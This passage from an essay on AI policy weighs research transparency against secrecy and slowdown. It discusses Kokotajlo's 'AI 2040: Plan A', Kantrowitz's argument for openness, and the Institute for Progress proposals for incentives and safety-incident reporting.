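This reply is stronger for China than for American competitors, which don't have a state's intelligence services. If a domestic rival learned from a published score that it was only slightly behind, the risks of close races described in the race models would apply, unless developers had already agreed how to respond. Kokotajlo also thinks outside researchers would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem. His figure is a guess, but even a much smaller increase would be valuable if the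 company acted on what the researchers found.

### Openness as a source of strength

In 1989, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy could help a country briefly in an emergency but would eventually hold back its technology. Outside experts can't correct a secret project's mistakes, so its managers tend to settle technical disputes by politics. Outsiders also can't see waste or corruption. Kantrowitz therefore expected open societies to develop better technology than secretive ones.

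Kantrowitz offered few examples, and some secret organisations have done well for decades. The US National Security Agency, for example, probably knew of an important code-breaking technique years before academic researchers published it. His argument is also a problem for anyone who wants AI to slow down, because if openness produces better technology, it may well produce stronger AI sooner. His point about uncorrected mistakes is more useful, and it supports Kokotajlo's case for letting outsiders examine the models.

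### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which combines openness with a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is "total research transparency."

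The forum post *total research transparency would be nice* proposes that countries let each other see all their AI research. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's proposal, because China would learn American methods and the two countries would agree to limit how fast they used them.

Someone outside the agreement might also use the methods. An objection in the online discussion of *AI 2040* is that researchers who communicate freely might publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on giant computing clusters would no longer prevent extinction. Supporters could reply that governments can tighten the limits in time if they see such research early, whereas secret research might surprise everyone. But if the algorithm ran on a few ordinary machines, governments could hardly find everyone who used it. The plan would then need an exception for such discoveries, perhaps like the containment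 system in the MIRI draft.

### Moving effort away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offered a milder plan in response to the employees' letter of July 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to prepare for AI that automates AI research. The government would first specify the thresholds at which automation is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, it would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

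A limit based on perplexity would stop developers from improving their models past a common score, but they could still do other work. A company might move engineers from training methods to monitoring, or help hospitals use the models it already had. This should make the limit easier for companies to accept.

Fist and colleagues aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would sacrifice little if the danger proved unlikely. They also want to avoid putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that a few companies could exploit.

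Their advice on secrecy largely follows the distinction between position and methods. They want companies to publish more about how far they have automated research and how they manage the risks, but accept that some recent breakthroughs may need to stay secret, particularly those foreign companies can't match. They doubt that publishing general technical trends would change the balance with China, because leading American and Chinese companies probably know them already. Like Aschenbrenner, they also want to extend the American lead and use the extra time to manage risks.

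They would legally require disclosure only for matters such as risk management and safety incidents. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These requirements would cover some of the hidden use that worries Kokotajlo, though the public would not see the summaries.

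Shifts in effort are harder to enforce than incident reporting because companies can relabel research. Wider use of existing models would also help pay for the next one. Fist and colleagues could reply that better disclosure would help officials notice relabelling, and that their preparations would be useful even if the government never had to act on a threshold. This defends the preparations better than the incentives, because a developer could move half its researchers to safety and still use a training method it had already discovered.
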